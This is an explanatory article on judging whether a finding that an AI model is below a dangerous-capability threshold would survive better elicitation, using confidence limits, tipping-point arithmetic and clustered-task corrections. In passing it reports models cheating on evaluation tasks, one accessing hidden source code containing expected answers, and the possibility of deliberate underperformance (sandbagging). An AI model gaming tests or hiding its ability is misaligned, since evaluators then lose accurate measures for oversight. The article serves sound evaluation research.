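# How large an elicitation gap would overturn a finding that an AI model is below a capability threshold

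## Below-threshold verdicts and the elicitation gap

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. They often report that a model is below the threshold at which they would have to add safeguards. The reliability of this finding depends on how hard the testers worked to get good results from the model. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave an example in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A model that solves 5% of tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) might solve 30% with 50 million, which could put it above a threshold. These figures are hypothetical, but AISI did measure smaller gains from higher token limits on its own tasks. If the threshold were 20%, whether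 the model fell below it would depend on the token limit the testers chose.

A model can therefore score below the threshold on a test even though its actual capability is above it. One way to deal with this is to calculate how much the test would have to underestimate the model for the finding to be wrong, and then ask whether an underestimate that large is likely.

### What the verdict covers

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such thresholds a core component of AI companies' safety frameworks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. *What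 Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) argues that experts should settle the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in.

OpenAI's wording does not specify a success rate, so testers have to choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and decide what score would count as reaching the threshold. The calculation uses that score as an input, so it will not show whether the tasks were badly chosen.

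A *below-threshold verdict* is a report's conclusion that a model has not reached a capability threshold. Testers reach every such verdict after some amount of *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) they use to draw out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

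The *target elicitation* is the level of elicitation effort that the verdict is meant to cover, such as that of a well-resourced attacker. The *elicitation gap* is then a subtraction:

elicitation gap = success rate under the target elicitation − success rate under the elicitation actually used

In AISI's illustration, if testers stopped at 2 million tokens but the attacker of concern can pay for 50 million, the gap is 25 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses "publication elicitation gap" for a different gap, the distance between the models that academic papers test and the models that readers take those papers to be about. Its point that a claim about a model's capabilities only describes a test configuration if it doesn't explain the elicitation also applies here.

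Choosing the target is harder than defining it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but leaves the right amount of effort as an open question because further improvement is always possible. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skill of evaluators with those of attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the lone terrorists it stands in for, but no team can match the whole research community that will work on a model once anyone can download it. Elicitation methods also improve after release, so the target has to specify a date as well as an attacker.

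When the concern is a model acting on its own, testers have no human attacker to match. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that testers would then have to get close to the model's true limit, and that it is unclear how they could justify claiming they had. A model might even underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Companies can leave the target vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this point. The company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its methods, but did not tie them to the effort real attackers would make.

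### Why the gap runs one way

If the target includes everything the testers tried, the elicitation gap cannot be negative. An attacker with additional options can still use the testers' setup, so the attacker's best achievable success rate is at least as high as the testers'.

Some changes to a model's setup may still lower its performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw this in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR expresses ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold (the software that lets a model act step by step) and under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. An attacker who got worse results from a new scaffold would switch back to the old one.

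However, testers sometimes have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. The gap relative to those attackers can then be negative, in which case the reported score already overestimates what they could achieve with the model.

### An invented example, and what more trials can do

In a hypothetical test, a model solves 12 of 100 independent tasks. The threshold is a 30% success rate, and the testers have agreed to report "below" only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is under 30%. The standard exact method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a limit of about 18.7%. If the model's true success rate under the test conditions were higher than that, it would solve 12 or fewer tasks less than 5% of the time. Since the limit is under 30%, the testers report "below".

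The invented example assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026) gives the usual correction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With families of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 100 tasks carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

The 18.7% limit allows only for sampling error, the chance variation in which tasks came up and how each run went. More trials reduce that error. If the invented model solved 120 tasks out of 1,000, the limit would fall to about 13.8%, and with 1,200 out of 10,000 it would be about 12.5%. But suppose the testers set the token budget too low, and a patient attacker could get a 35% success rate from the same model. If the true rate under the testers' setup is 12%, the gap is 23 points. With more trials, the testers would measure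 the 12% more precisely, but the gap would stay the same. This is a systematic error, which pushes every trial in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

Kaur makes the same point about tests for harmful outputs. The observed rate depends partly on the model and partly on how the testers elicited, sampled and scored the outputs, and which threat they had in mind. For rare harms, a test that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the model could not produce the output under any procedure, however many trials the test includes. Similarly, AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that when a single run fails on a long task, it may only mean that the budget ran out.

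### Two questions

Some researchers conclude that below-threshold verdicts cannot be trusted at all. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Their best evidence is a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark, then 71% after another team built a better scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each score as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions.

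That is sound, but companies and regulators still have to make decisions. Although scores of 3% and 29% are both lower bounds, 29% is much more worrying when the threshold is 30%.

It helps to separate two questions. The first is how large the elicitation gap must be to reverse the verdict, which can be calculated from the test results and the decision rule without knowing the real gap. The second is whether a gap that large is plausible, which is a judgement based on evidence about attackers, the gains from better elicitation in similar models, and how thorough the testers were.

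Judging whether a below-threshold verdict would survive better elicitation requires knowing both how far the model scored below the threshold and how many points better elicitation tends to add. A 20-point shortfall is reassuring if better elicitation tends to add 2 points, but not if it tends to add 40. Similarly, a typical gain of 10 points would probably reverse the verdict for a model 5 points below the threshold, but not for one 25 points below.

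Epidemiologists used this reasoning in the 1950s argument over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers developed the disease far more often than non-smokers, but sceptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Such a hidden common cause is called a confounder. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strong it would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the risk, as the guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recounts, so a confounder would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. Nobody could identify such a trait, although Cornfield had not proved that none existed.

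The AI case is less reassuring in one respect, because some elicitation gap almost always exists, whereas Fisher's trait might not have. The argument is therefore about the gap's size.

A more recent example, from medicine, shows both steps. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through a simulated study in which some patients never return their questionnaires. The estimated benefit of the treatment disappears if the missing patients in the treated group did 7.2 points worse than the statistical model predicted. Statistical significance is lost at about 4.7 points. The second step is to judge whether differences this large are plausible. Patients who did not respond differed from those who did by roughly 4 to 6 points, so a further hidden difference of 7.2 is at the edge of what is plausible. A difference of 4.7 is within the observed range, so the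 claim of significance is much weaker than the claim of some benefit.

### Where the arithmetic comes from

Three statistical methods can supply the arithmetic:

- *Worst-case bounds* give the lowest and highest results possible when nothing is assumed about the outcomes nobody observed. Researchers in a study that STROBE quotes did not know which contraceptive pill some patients had taken, so they reran the analysis as if all of those patients had taken one type, and then as if all had taken the other. The economist Charles Manski put bounds of this kind on a general footing in 1990. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) credits him with showing that they hold whatever the unobserved confounders may be.
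- *Tipping-point analysis* starts from the reported result and makes the assumptions about missing data steadily less favourable until the conclusion flips. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes its use in two drug trials, evoke and evoke+. It is a close relative of the bounds: *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* shows that one can set a bound equal to zero and solve for the assumption that gets it there.
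- The *E-value* descends from Cornfield's argument. It is the minimum strength, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an association.

All three are ways of working out how bad the unseen part of the data would have to be to change the conclusion. For a capability test, the unseen part is what the model would have done under the target elicitation.

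### How much of this evaluators already do

AI evaluators publish parts of this analysis, and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to a complete one. Its main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised that to 3 hours 28 minutes, counting the model's cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, and doing both raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged that none of these changes would alter its finding of low risk. It also projected an upper bound of 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the following six months, and considered even that too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. It did not give the time horizon at which it would have changed its finding, so a reader cannot tell how far below that point its estimates were.

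The omission matters more when the estimates are far apart. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Scores can also be too high. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden source code containing the expected answer. If leaked answers inflate a score, the gap needed to reverse the verdict is larger than it appears.

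OpenAI counts a model's refusals as successes to get a "conservative upper bound" on performance, according to a passage from its safety report quoted in the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. This is only a partial worst-case bound, because it accounts for ability hidden by refusals but not for runs that failed for lack of tokens or a decent scaffold.

No developer or evaluator appears to have published the whole calculation for a below-threshold verdict, so the calculation is an adaptation from medicine and economics, not an established practice. Related statistical work has other aims. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) varies the statistical model behind the time horizons, while *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) bounds how common something is when language models do the labelling. *Safety case template for frontier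 AI* (2024) proposes conservative thresholds to compensate for imperfect elicitation. Many reports also lack the figures the calculation would need. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

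## Calculating the gap that would overturn a reported score

The tipping point is the smallest elicitation gap that would overturn a below-threshold finding. Calculating it takes only a subtraction or a division, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

### What has to be fixed first

Testers need to fix the quantity they are measuring, the threshold, the decision rule and the target elicitation, preferably before they see any results.

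The success rate might be measured per attempt or per task. Suppose a model had a 12% chance of success on each attempt at a task. With ten attempts at every task, it would solve about 72% of them at least once. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the increase would be smaller, but 30% in one attempt and 30% within ten attempts are still very different thresholds. Kaur describes a case in which Anthropic reported only one of the two rates. Anthropic found that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot work out the rate per response, which matters more to users, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

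In the invented example, the model attempts each of the 100 tasks once, and the quantity is the share of tasks it solves.

Without a threshold, testers have nothing to compare a score with. Readers can choose their own, but the answer depends heavily on which one they pick. For example, an upper confidence limit of 18% is well below a threshold of 30% but very close to one of 20%. Reporting standards have begun to cover this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a checklist version of the standard. The checklist items include whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether it gives measures of uncertainty and the number of runs.

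The decision rule determines which figure to compare with the threshold. If testers report "below" whenever the observed rate is under 30%, it takes a larger elicitation gap to overturn the finding than if they require the upper confidence limit to be under 30%. If a team reaches its verdict by weighing the score against expert impressions and other tests, the gap can't be calculated from the score alone, because nobody has said what score would have changed the verdict.

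The formulas do not include the target elicitation, but readers need it to judge whether the result is reassuring. A gap of 11 points might be larger than a lone amateur could produce but much smaller than a well-funded laboratory could.

Testers also need to publish the number of successes and the number of tasks. A score of 12% could mean 3 successes in 25 tasks or 120 in 1,000, and these support very different conclusions.

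### The upper confidence limit

The Wilson method, an approximation that is easier to calculate than Clopper–Pearson, gives an upper limit of 18.4% for the invented example instead of 18.7%. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) sets out the formula, which for the upper limit is:

U = [k + z²/2 + z√n × √(p(1 − p) + z²/4n)] ÷ (n + z²)

Here k is the number of successes, n is the number of tasks, p is k/n, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit.

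Many evaluators use a simpler formula that assumes the observed rate follows a bell curve. It would give 17.3% here, which makes the verdict look about one percentage point safer than it is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson intervals came close to 95%, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The paper therefore recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

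The wider Clopper–Pearson interval is arguably the better choice when the verdict concerns safety. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) compares the common methods and finds that only Clopper–Pearson guarantees its stated confidence level whatever the true rate is. The Wilson method's one-sided upper limits tend to be too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. In the invented example, the choice of method changes the limit by only 0.3 points. The Wilson formula also works with fractional sample sizes, which is useful when tasks are not independent.

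### Three ways to express the tipping point

The most direct way to express the elicitation gap is as a difference in success rates. Let r be the model's true success rate under the test conditions and g the elicitation gap. The model's success rate under the target elicitation is then r + g, which reaches the threshold T when g = T − r. Since r is not known exactly, it can be replaced with the observed rate p, which gives a tipping point of T − p, or 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points. Using the upper confidence limit U instead gives T − U, or 30 − 18.4 = 11.6 points.

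The second scale is elicitation sensitivity, which is the share of the tasks a model could solve under the target elicitation that it does solve in the test. If the sensitivity is s and every recorded success is genuine, then:

observed rate = s × rate under the target elicitation

A model that could solve 30% of the tasks would score 15% on a test with a sensitivity, s, of 0.5. Dividing the observed rate, p, by s gives the rate under the target elicitation, which reaches the threshold, T, when s = p/T. For the invented model, this is 12/30 = 0.40. Using the upper limit, U, instead of p gives U/T = 0.61, so the below-threshold finding holds only if the test draws out more than 61% of what the model could do.

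Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by noting that positive results come both from infected people whom the test detects and from uninfected people whom it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

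true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If it is 1, meaning no false positives, the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by the sensitivity.

False positives can matter a great deal when the observed rate is low. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error was so large mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

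A false success is a task that testers mark as solved although the model could not really solve it, perhaps because the answer had leaked. Suppose this happened on 5% of the tasks the hypothetical model could not solve. The tipping sensitivity, calculated from the upper limit, would fall from 0.61 to 0.50, so the test could miss more of the model's ability before the verdict was overturned. Assuming no false successes is therefore the cautious choice.

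AI researchers already use the Rogan–Gladen correction when one language model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a set of answers with known labels. Sensitivity is harder to estimate for elicitation, because nobody has a list of the tasks a new model could solve under the target elicitation. Testers can get some evidence by running the same elicitation procedure on a model known to have the ability. Any proposed sensitivity must also be consistent with the score. If a model solves 12% of the tasks, the sensitivity can't be 0.10, because that would mean the model could solve 120% of them.

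The third scale uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 30% success rate corresponds to odds of 0.43, and a 12% rate to odds of 0.136. The tipping odds ratio is the odds at the threshold divided by the odds at the observed rate or the upper limit:

tipping odds ratio = [T/(1 − T)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)], or the same with U in place of p

In the invented example, better elicitation would have to multiply the odds of success by 3.14 starting from the observed rate, or by 1.90 starting from the upper limit.

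| Scale | From the observed rate (12%) | From the upper limit (18.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive gap | 18 points | 11.6 points |
| Elicitation sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Odds ratio | 3.14 | 1.90 |

A verdict is fragile if the tipping gap or the odds ratio is small. It is also fragile if the tipping sensitivity is close to 1, because the verdict then holds only if the test draws out nearly everything the model can do. With the exact limit of 18.7%, the right-hand column would show a gap of 11.3 points, a sensitivity of 0.62 and an odds ratio of 1.86.

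### Why the figures from the upper limit should come first

The tipping points from the observed rate ignore the size of the test. Here are three invented results with the same 12% success rate and the same 30% threshold:

| Result | Upper limit | Gap from observed rate | Gap from upper limit | Tipping sensitivity from upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 25 | 26.5% | 18 points | 3.5 points | 0.88 |
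| 12 of 100 | 18.4% | 18 points | 11.6 points | 0.61 |
| 120 of 1,000 | 13.8% | 18 points | 16.2 points | 0.46 |

A 4-point gain from better elicitation would overturn the finding from the 25-task test, but a report that gave only the 18-point gap would make that finding look as secure as the one from the 1,000-task test.

The decision rule also refers to the upper limit, so the testers can no longer report "below" once the gap raises that limit to 30%.

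A gap can be large enough to overturn the finding that a model is below the threshold but too small to show that the model is above it. If the gap were 12 points, the best estimate of the model's success rate under the target elicitation would be 24%, still below 30%, but the testers could no longer rule out 30% with the confidence they had promised. At 18 points, the best estimate would reach 30%. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the invented model is 7.6%, so the gap would have to exceed 22.4 points before testers could say with the same confidence that the model was above the threshold. For any gap between 11.6 and 22.4 points, the test cannot establish whether the model is above or below the threshold.

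The 18-point figure is still worth publishing because the 11.6-point figure would approach it if testers ran more tasks and the success rate stayed at 12%. If a realistic elicitation gap is 14 points, a larger test could therefore restore the finding that the model is below the threshold. A 25-point gap exceeds both figures, so testers would have to improve their elicitation instead.

### Choosing a scale

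The additive gap, the sensitivity and the odds ratio all describe the point at which the model's success rate under the target elicitation reaches the threshold. If someone has measured that rate directly, all three lead to the same conclusion. Usually nobody has, so evaluators have to use evidence from another model or test. The choice of scale then matters because it determines how they apply a gain measured in one setting to another.

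Suppose, as a further invention, that better prompts and tools raised an older model's score from 40% to 60% on similar tasks. That is a gain of 20 points. It is also an odds ratio of 2.25, and it implies that the original test had a sensitivity of 0.67. Applying each version of the gain to the new model's upper limit of 18.4% gives a different answer:

| What stays the same | New upper limit | "Below" verdict |
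|---|---|---|
| A gain of 20 points | 38.4% | Fails |
| An odds ratio of 2.25 | 33.6% | Fails |
| A sensitivity of 0.67 | 27.6% | Holds |

The same evidence overturns the finding on only two of the three scales. Someone could get the answer they wanted by choosing the scale after seeing the results, so testers should choose it beforehand and publish the tipping point on all three.

The scale also affects how robust a verdict looks when the threshold is very low or very high. Suppose even a 2% success rate on a dangerous task would be alarming, and a model's upper limit is 0.5%. The tipping gap is only 1.5 points, but the sensitivity would have to fall to 0.25, meaning the test missed three-quarters of what the model could do. A model with an upper limit of 70% and a threshold of 90% has a much larger tipping gap of 20 points, but its tipping sensitivity is 0.78, so a test that missed just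 a quarter of the model's ability would give the wrong verdict.

The best way to express the gap depends on what went wrong with the elicitation. If a tool crashed at random in a third of the runs, it would remove about a third of the successes, and sensitivity describes that well. The odds ratio suits changes that make most tasks somewhat easier, such as clearer instructions. Unlike the additive gap, it never predicts a success rate above 100%. The additive gap is best when testers have run the same model on the same tasks under both setups, because they can then measure the gap directly, without assuming anything about how it carries over.

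The tipping odds ratio applies to the overall success rate, and multiplying the odds on every task by the same factor usually has a smaller effect. For example, the invented model's 12% could come from 10 tasks with a 93% chance of success and 90 with a 3% chance. Multiplying the odds on each task by 3.14 would then raise the overall rate only to about 18%, because the easy tasks have almost no room to improve and the hard ones start near zero. To reach 30%, the odds on every task would have to rise about ninefold. If testers have measured the effect of better elicitation task by task, they should apply it to each task and average the resulting success rates.

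Testers can also express the gap as the number of individual failures that would have to become successes. If they know how performance changes with token budget or task length, they can convert the gap into those units, which may be easier to compare with an attacker's resources.

### When the model solves nothing

Reports on dangerous capabilities often include a test on which the model failed every task. Suppose another hypothetical model solves 0 of 30 tasks, and the threshold is again 30%. If we use the observed rate, the tipping gap is 30 percentage points, the tipping sensitivity is zero and the tipping odds ratio is infinite. These values would seem to mean that no elicitation fault could have hidden a dangerous model.

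The odds ratio is infinite only because its denominator is zero. A model that solved 0 of 3 tasks would also have an infinite odds ratio, yet a model exactly at the 30% threshold would fail all three 34% of the time. Medical researchers have the same problem with relative risks. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains that if one group in a trial has no events, the ratio is zero or infinite and researchers cannot easily report a confidence interval for it.

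The upper limit gives a usable answer. It is the success rate at which 30 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact formula, which for a 95% limit is:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 tasks, the limit is 9.5%. The tipping gap is therefore 20.5 points, the tipping sensitivity 0.32 and the tipping odds ratio 4.08. The "rule of three", a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of tasks and gives 10%. The Wilson formula gives 8.3%, which is too low here because a model with that success rate would fail all 30 tasks about 7.5% of the time. The exact formula is just as easy, so there is no reason to prefer Wilson when the model solves no tasks.

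The formula also gives the minimum number of consecutive failures testers need before they can report "below". They need nine for a 30% threshold, 59 for a 5% threshold, and 299 for a 1% threshold. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful outputs give an upper limit of 0.57%, which would be useful evidence against a 1% rate but not against a 0.1% rate.

By the arithmetic alone, 0 of 30 is a stronger result than 12 of 100, since overturning it would take a gap of 20.5 points instead of 11.6. But 12 successes at least show that the model could use the tools and that the grader could recognise a correct answer. Testers would see a score of zero if the model lacked the ability, but also if a broken tool stopped every run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to find out how many patients the researchers studied, for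 how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

A result of zero can be badly misleading. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a commercial chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the quality scores from another part of the system. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limit on the share of conversations the check would flag was 3.7%. That limit was accurate, but it had little to do with how many conversations had problems.

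Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help when a check flags nothing, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. If the check had flagged 10% of conversations and had a sensitivity of 0.2, the corrected rate would have been 50%. Using the upper limit avoids the automatic zero. For the 0-of-30 result, the test needs a sensitivity above 0.32. The calculation cannot establish that the test is that sensitive, so testers need independent evidence, such as a successful run of the same procedure on a model known to have the ability.

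### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The upper limits so far assume independent tasks, but tasks that come in families provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the *design effect*, the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent.

For families of equal size, a good approximation is:

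design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the intra-family correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between families. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22% wider.

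With ten families of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 100 by 1.9 gives the effective sample size of about 53 mentioned earlier. Putting 53 into the Wilson formula, with the observed rate still at 12%, raises the upper limit from 18.4% to about 21.3%. The tipping gap shrinks by a quarter, from 11.6 points to 8.7, while the tipping sensitivity rises from 0.61 to 0.71 and the tipping odds ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.59.

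A strong enough correlation would reduce the tipping gap to zero. The gap is 5.2 points at a correlation of 0.25. At about 0.52, the upper limit reaches 30%, and the testers could not report "below" even with perfect elicitation.

The correlation between related questions varies widely across real benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.896, which gave a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of only 127 to 133. For a model scoring 75%, the margin of error grew from 1.2 points either way to 7.5. With a correlation that high, the invented model's upper limit would be about 36%, well above the threshold. The 84 programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026) share only 11 game environments, but the correlation within environments was approximately zero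 and the design effect was 1.00. Shared materials are therefore a reason to measure the correlation, but testers cannot infer its size from the sharing alone.

Testers also need to avoid counting repeated attempts as extra tasks. If they run each of 100 tasks five times, they have 500 results but still only 100 tasks, and five failures on one task may all have the same cause. OpenGameEval ran every task 16 times and avoided this mistake by resampling whole tasks to calculate its confidence intervals.

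The 21.3% limit is approximate. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. The problem is worse with few families. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried in simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model of the families reached the stated confidence level. Ordinary Wilson intervals and the usual correction for clustering did not. Ten families also provide little evidence about the correlation, so testers should report the tipping gap for a range of plausible correlations.

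### What a significance test leaves out

The closest published work on negative capability claims concerns the statistics of the test itself. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) works out when evaluators can conclude that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold, given the number of independent trials and successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their method to published evaluations and find that several widely cited negative findings are statistically underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

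An underpowered test has too few trials to show reliably that a model is below the threshold, even when it is. With 20 independent tasks and a 30% threshold, testers could report "below" at 95% confidence only if the model solved two or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 12% would score that low only 56% of the time. With 100 tasks, testers could report "below" with up to 22 successes, and the same model would stay within that limit more than 99% of the time. A negative finding from a very small test may therefore mean only that the test was too small to exclude a dangerous success rate.

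Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as results come in and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability really is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. For developers who test many capabilities at once, the paper provides corrections that limit the chance of a false "absent" finding anywhere in the set. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. If the invented test were one of five, each test would need a 99% limit instead of a 95% limit. The invented test's upper limit would then rise to 21.6%, and its tipping gap would shrink to 8.4 points.

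However, the test treats the model's success rate under test conditions as its true capability rate, so it does not account for an elicitation gap.

To check whether the verdict would hold with an elicitation gap of 10 points, evaluators can test whether the model's success rate under their own conditions is below 20% instead of 30%. The invented result passes this test, since a model with a true rate of 20% would solve 12 or fewer of 100 tasks only about 2.5% of the time. Allowing for a gap of 15 points lowers the threshold to 15%, and the result fails, because a model with that true rate would solve 12 or fewer about 25% of the time. The tipping gap is the largest allowance at which the result still passes, which is 11.3 points with the exact method.

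The same calculation can help testers decide how many tasks to use. If they expect a success rate of about 12% and want an 80% chance of reaching a below-threshold finding that would still hold with a 10-point gap, they need roughly 140 independent tasks. For a 15-point gap, they need roughly 820. If the gap might be 18 points or more, no number of tasks will be enough, because a model that solves 12% of the tasks under test conditions would then reach the 30% threshold.

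## Treating failed runs as missing outcomes

Clinical trials seldom get a result for every patient, because some move away or stop taking the drug. Statisticians then have to judge whether the drug worked without those results. Evaluators have much the same problem with failed runs. When a run stops at its token limit, they know the model did not solve the task within that limit, but not whether it would have solved it with the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

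A below-threshold verdict depends on how each task would have turned out under the target elicitation. Testers can be fairly sure that some failed runs would still have failed, because the model had working tools and plenty of tokens left and submitted a wrong answer anyway. The other failed runs are *unresolved failures*, which better elicitation might have turned into successes. Their outcomes under the target elicitation are missing, like those of patients who drop out of a clinical trial, so the statistical methods developed for missing patient outcomes apply to them too.

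In the invented example, the model solved 12 of 100 tasks. Suppose the testers read the transcripts of all 88 failures and class 38 as unresolved. Thirty of those runs hit the token limit, and eight ended in a refusal or a tool fault. The other 50 failures are resolved, meaning that the testers expect them to remain failures under the target elicitation.

### Which failures count as missing

The analogy with trials is weakest in deciding which outcomes count as missing. Nobody disputes which patients dropped out of a trial, but an evaluator has a recorded result for every task and must decide which failures to distrust. Two careful evaluators could read the same 88 transcripts and count 20 unresolved failures or 50, and all the calculations below depend on that count.

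METR proposed a way to make this judgement in 2024. It sorts failures into three classes:

- *Spurious* failures have little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix would remove them on almost any task. Refusals and crashed tools belong here, as does a bug that cuts off the task instructions.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or lose track of something it learned earlier in the task.
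- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix on one task that could cause trouble on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could produce mistakes elsewhere.

METR advises evaluators to correct for every spurious failure by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the fault and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. It says they should try to reduce real failures using a separate set of practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

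Spurious failures are clearly unresolved. Real failures come closest to being resolved, but METR says only that nobody knows whether more elicitation would help with them.

Classifying runs that hit a token limit takes judgement. In its lists, METR classes a run stopped early by a wrongly set limit as spurious, a run that spent its tokens on excessive checking as a tradeoff, and a model's misjudgement of how many tokens its approach will need as real. The 30 token-limit runs in the invented example could therefore fall into any of the three classes. The classification also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a tight token budget distorts a score meant to measure a model's general hacking ability. If the test is meant to measure one model with one particular budget,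 the score is accurate but may not carry over to real use. The verdict in the invented example covers an attacker with a larger budget, so the cautious choice is to count all 30 runs as unresolved.

METR called its guidelines reasoned guesses based on experience. It had not run a full evaluation using them, and had not tested experimentally whether the three classes are distinct or behave as described. Later research on transcripts provides indirect evidence about them.

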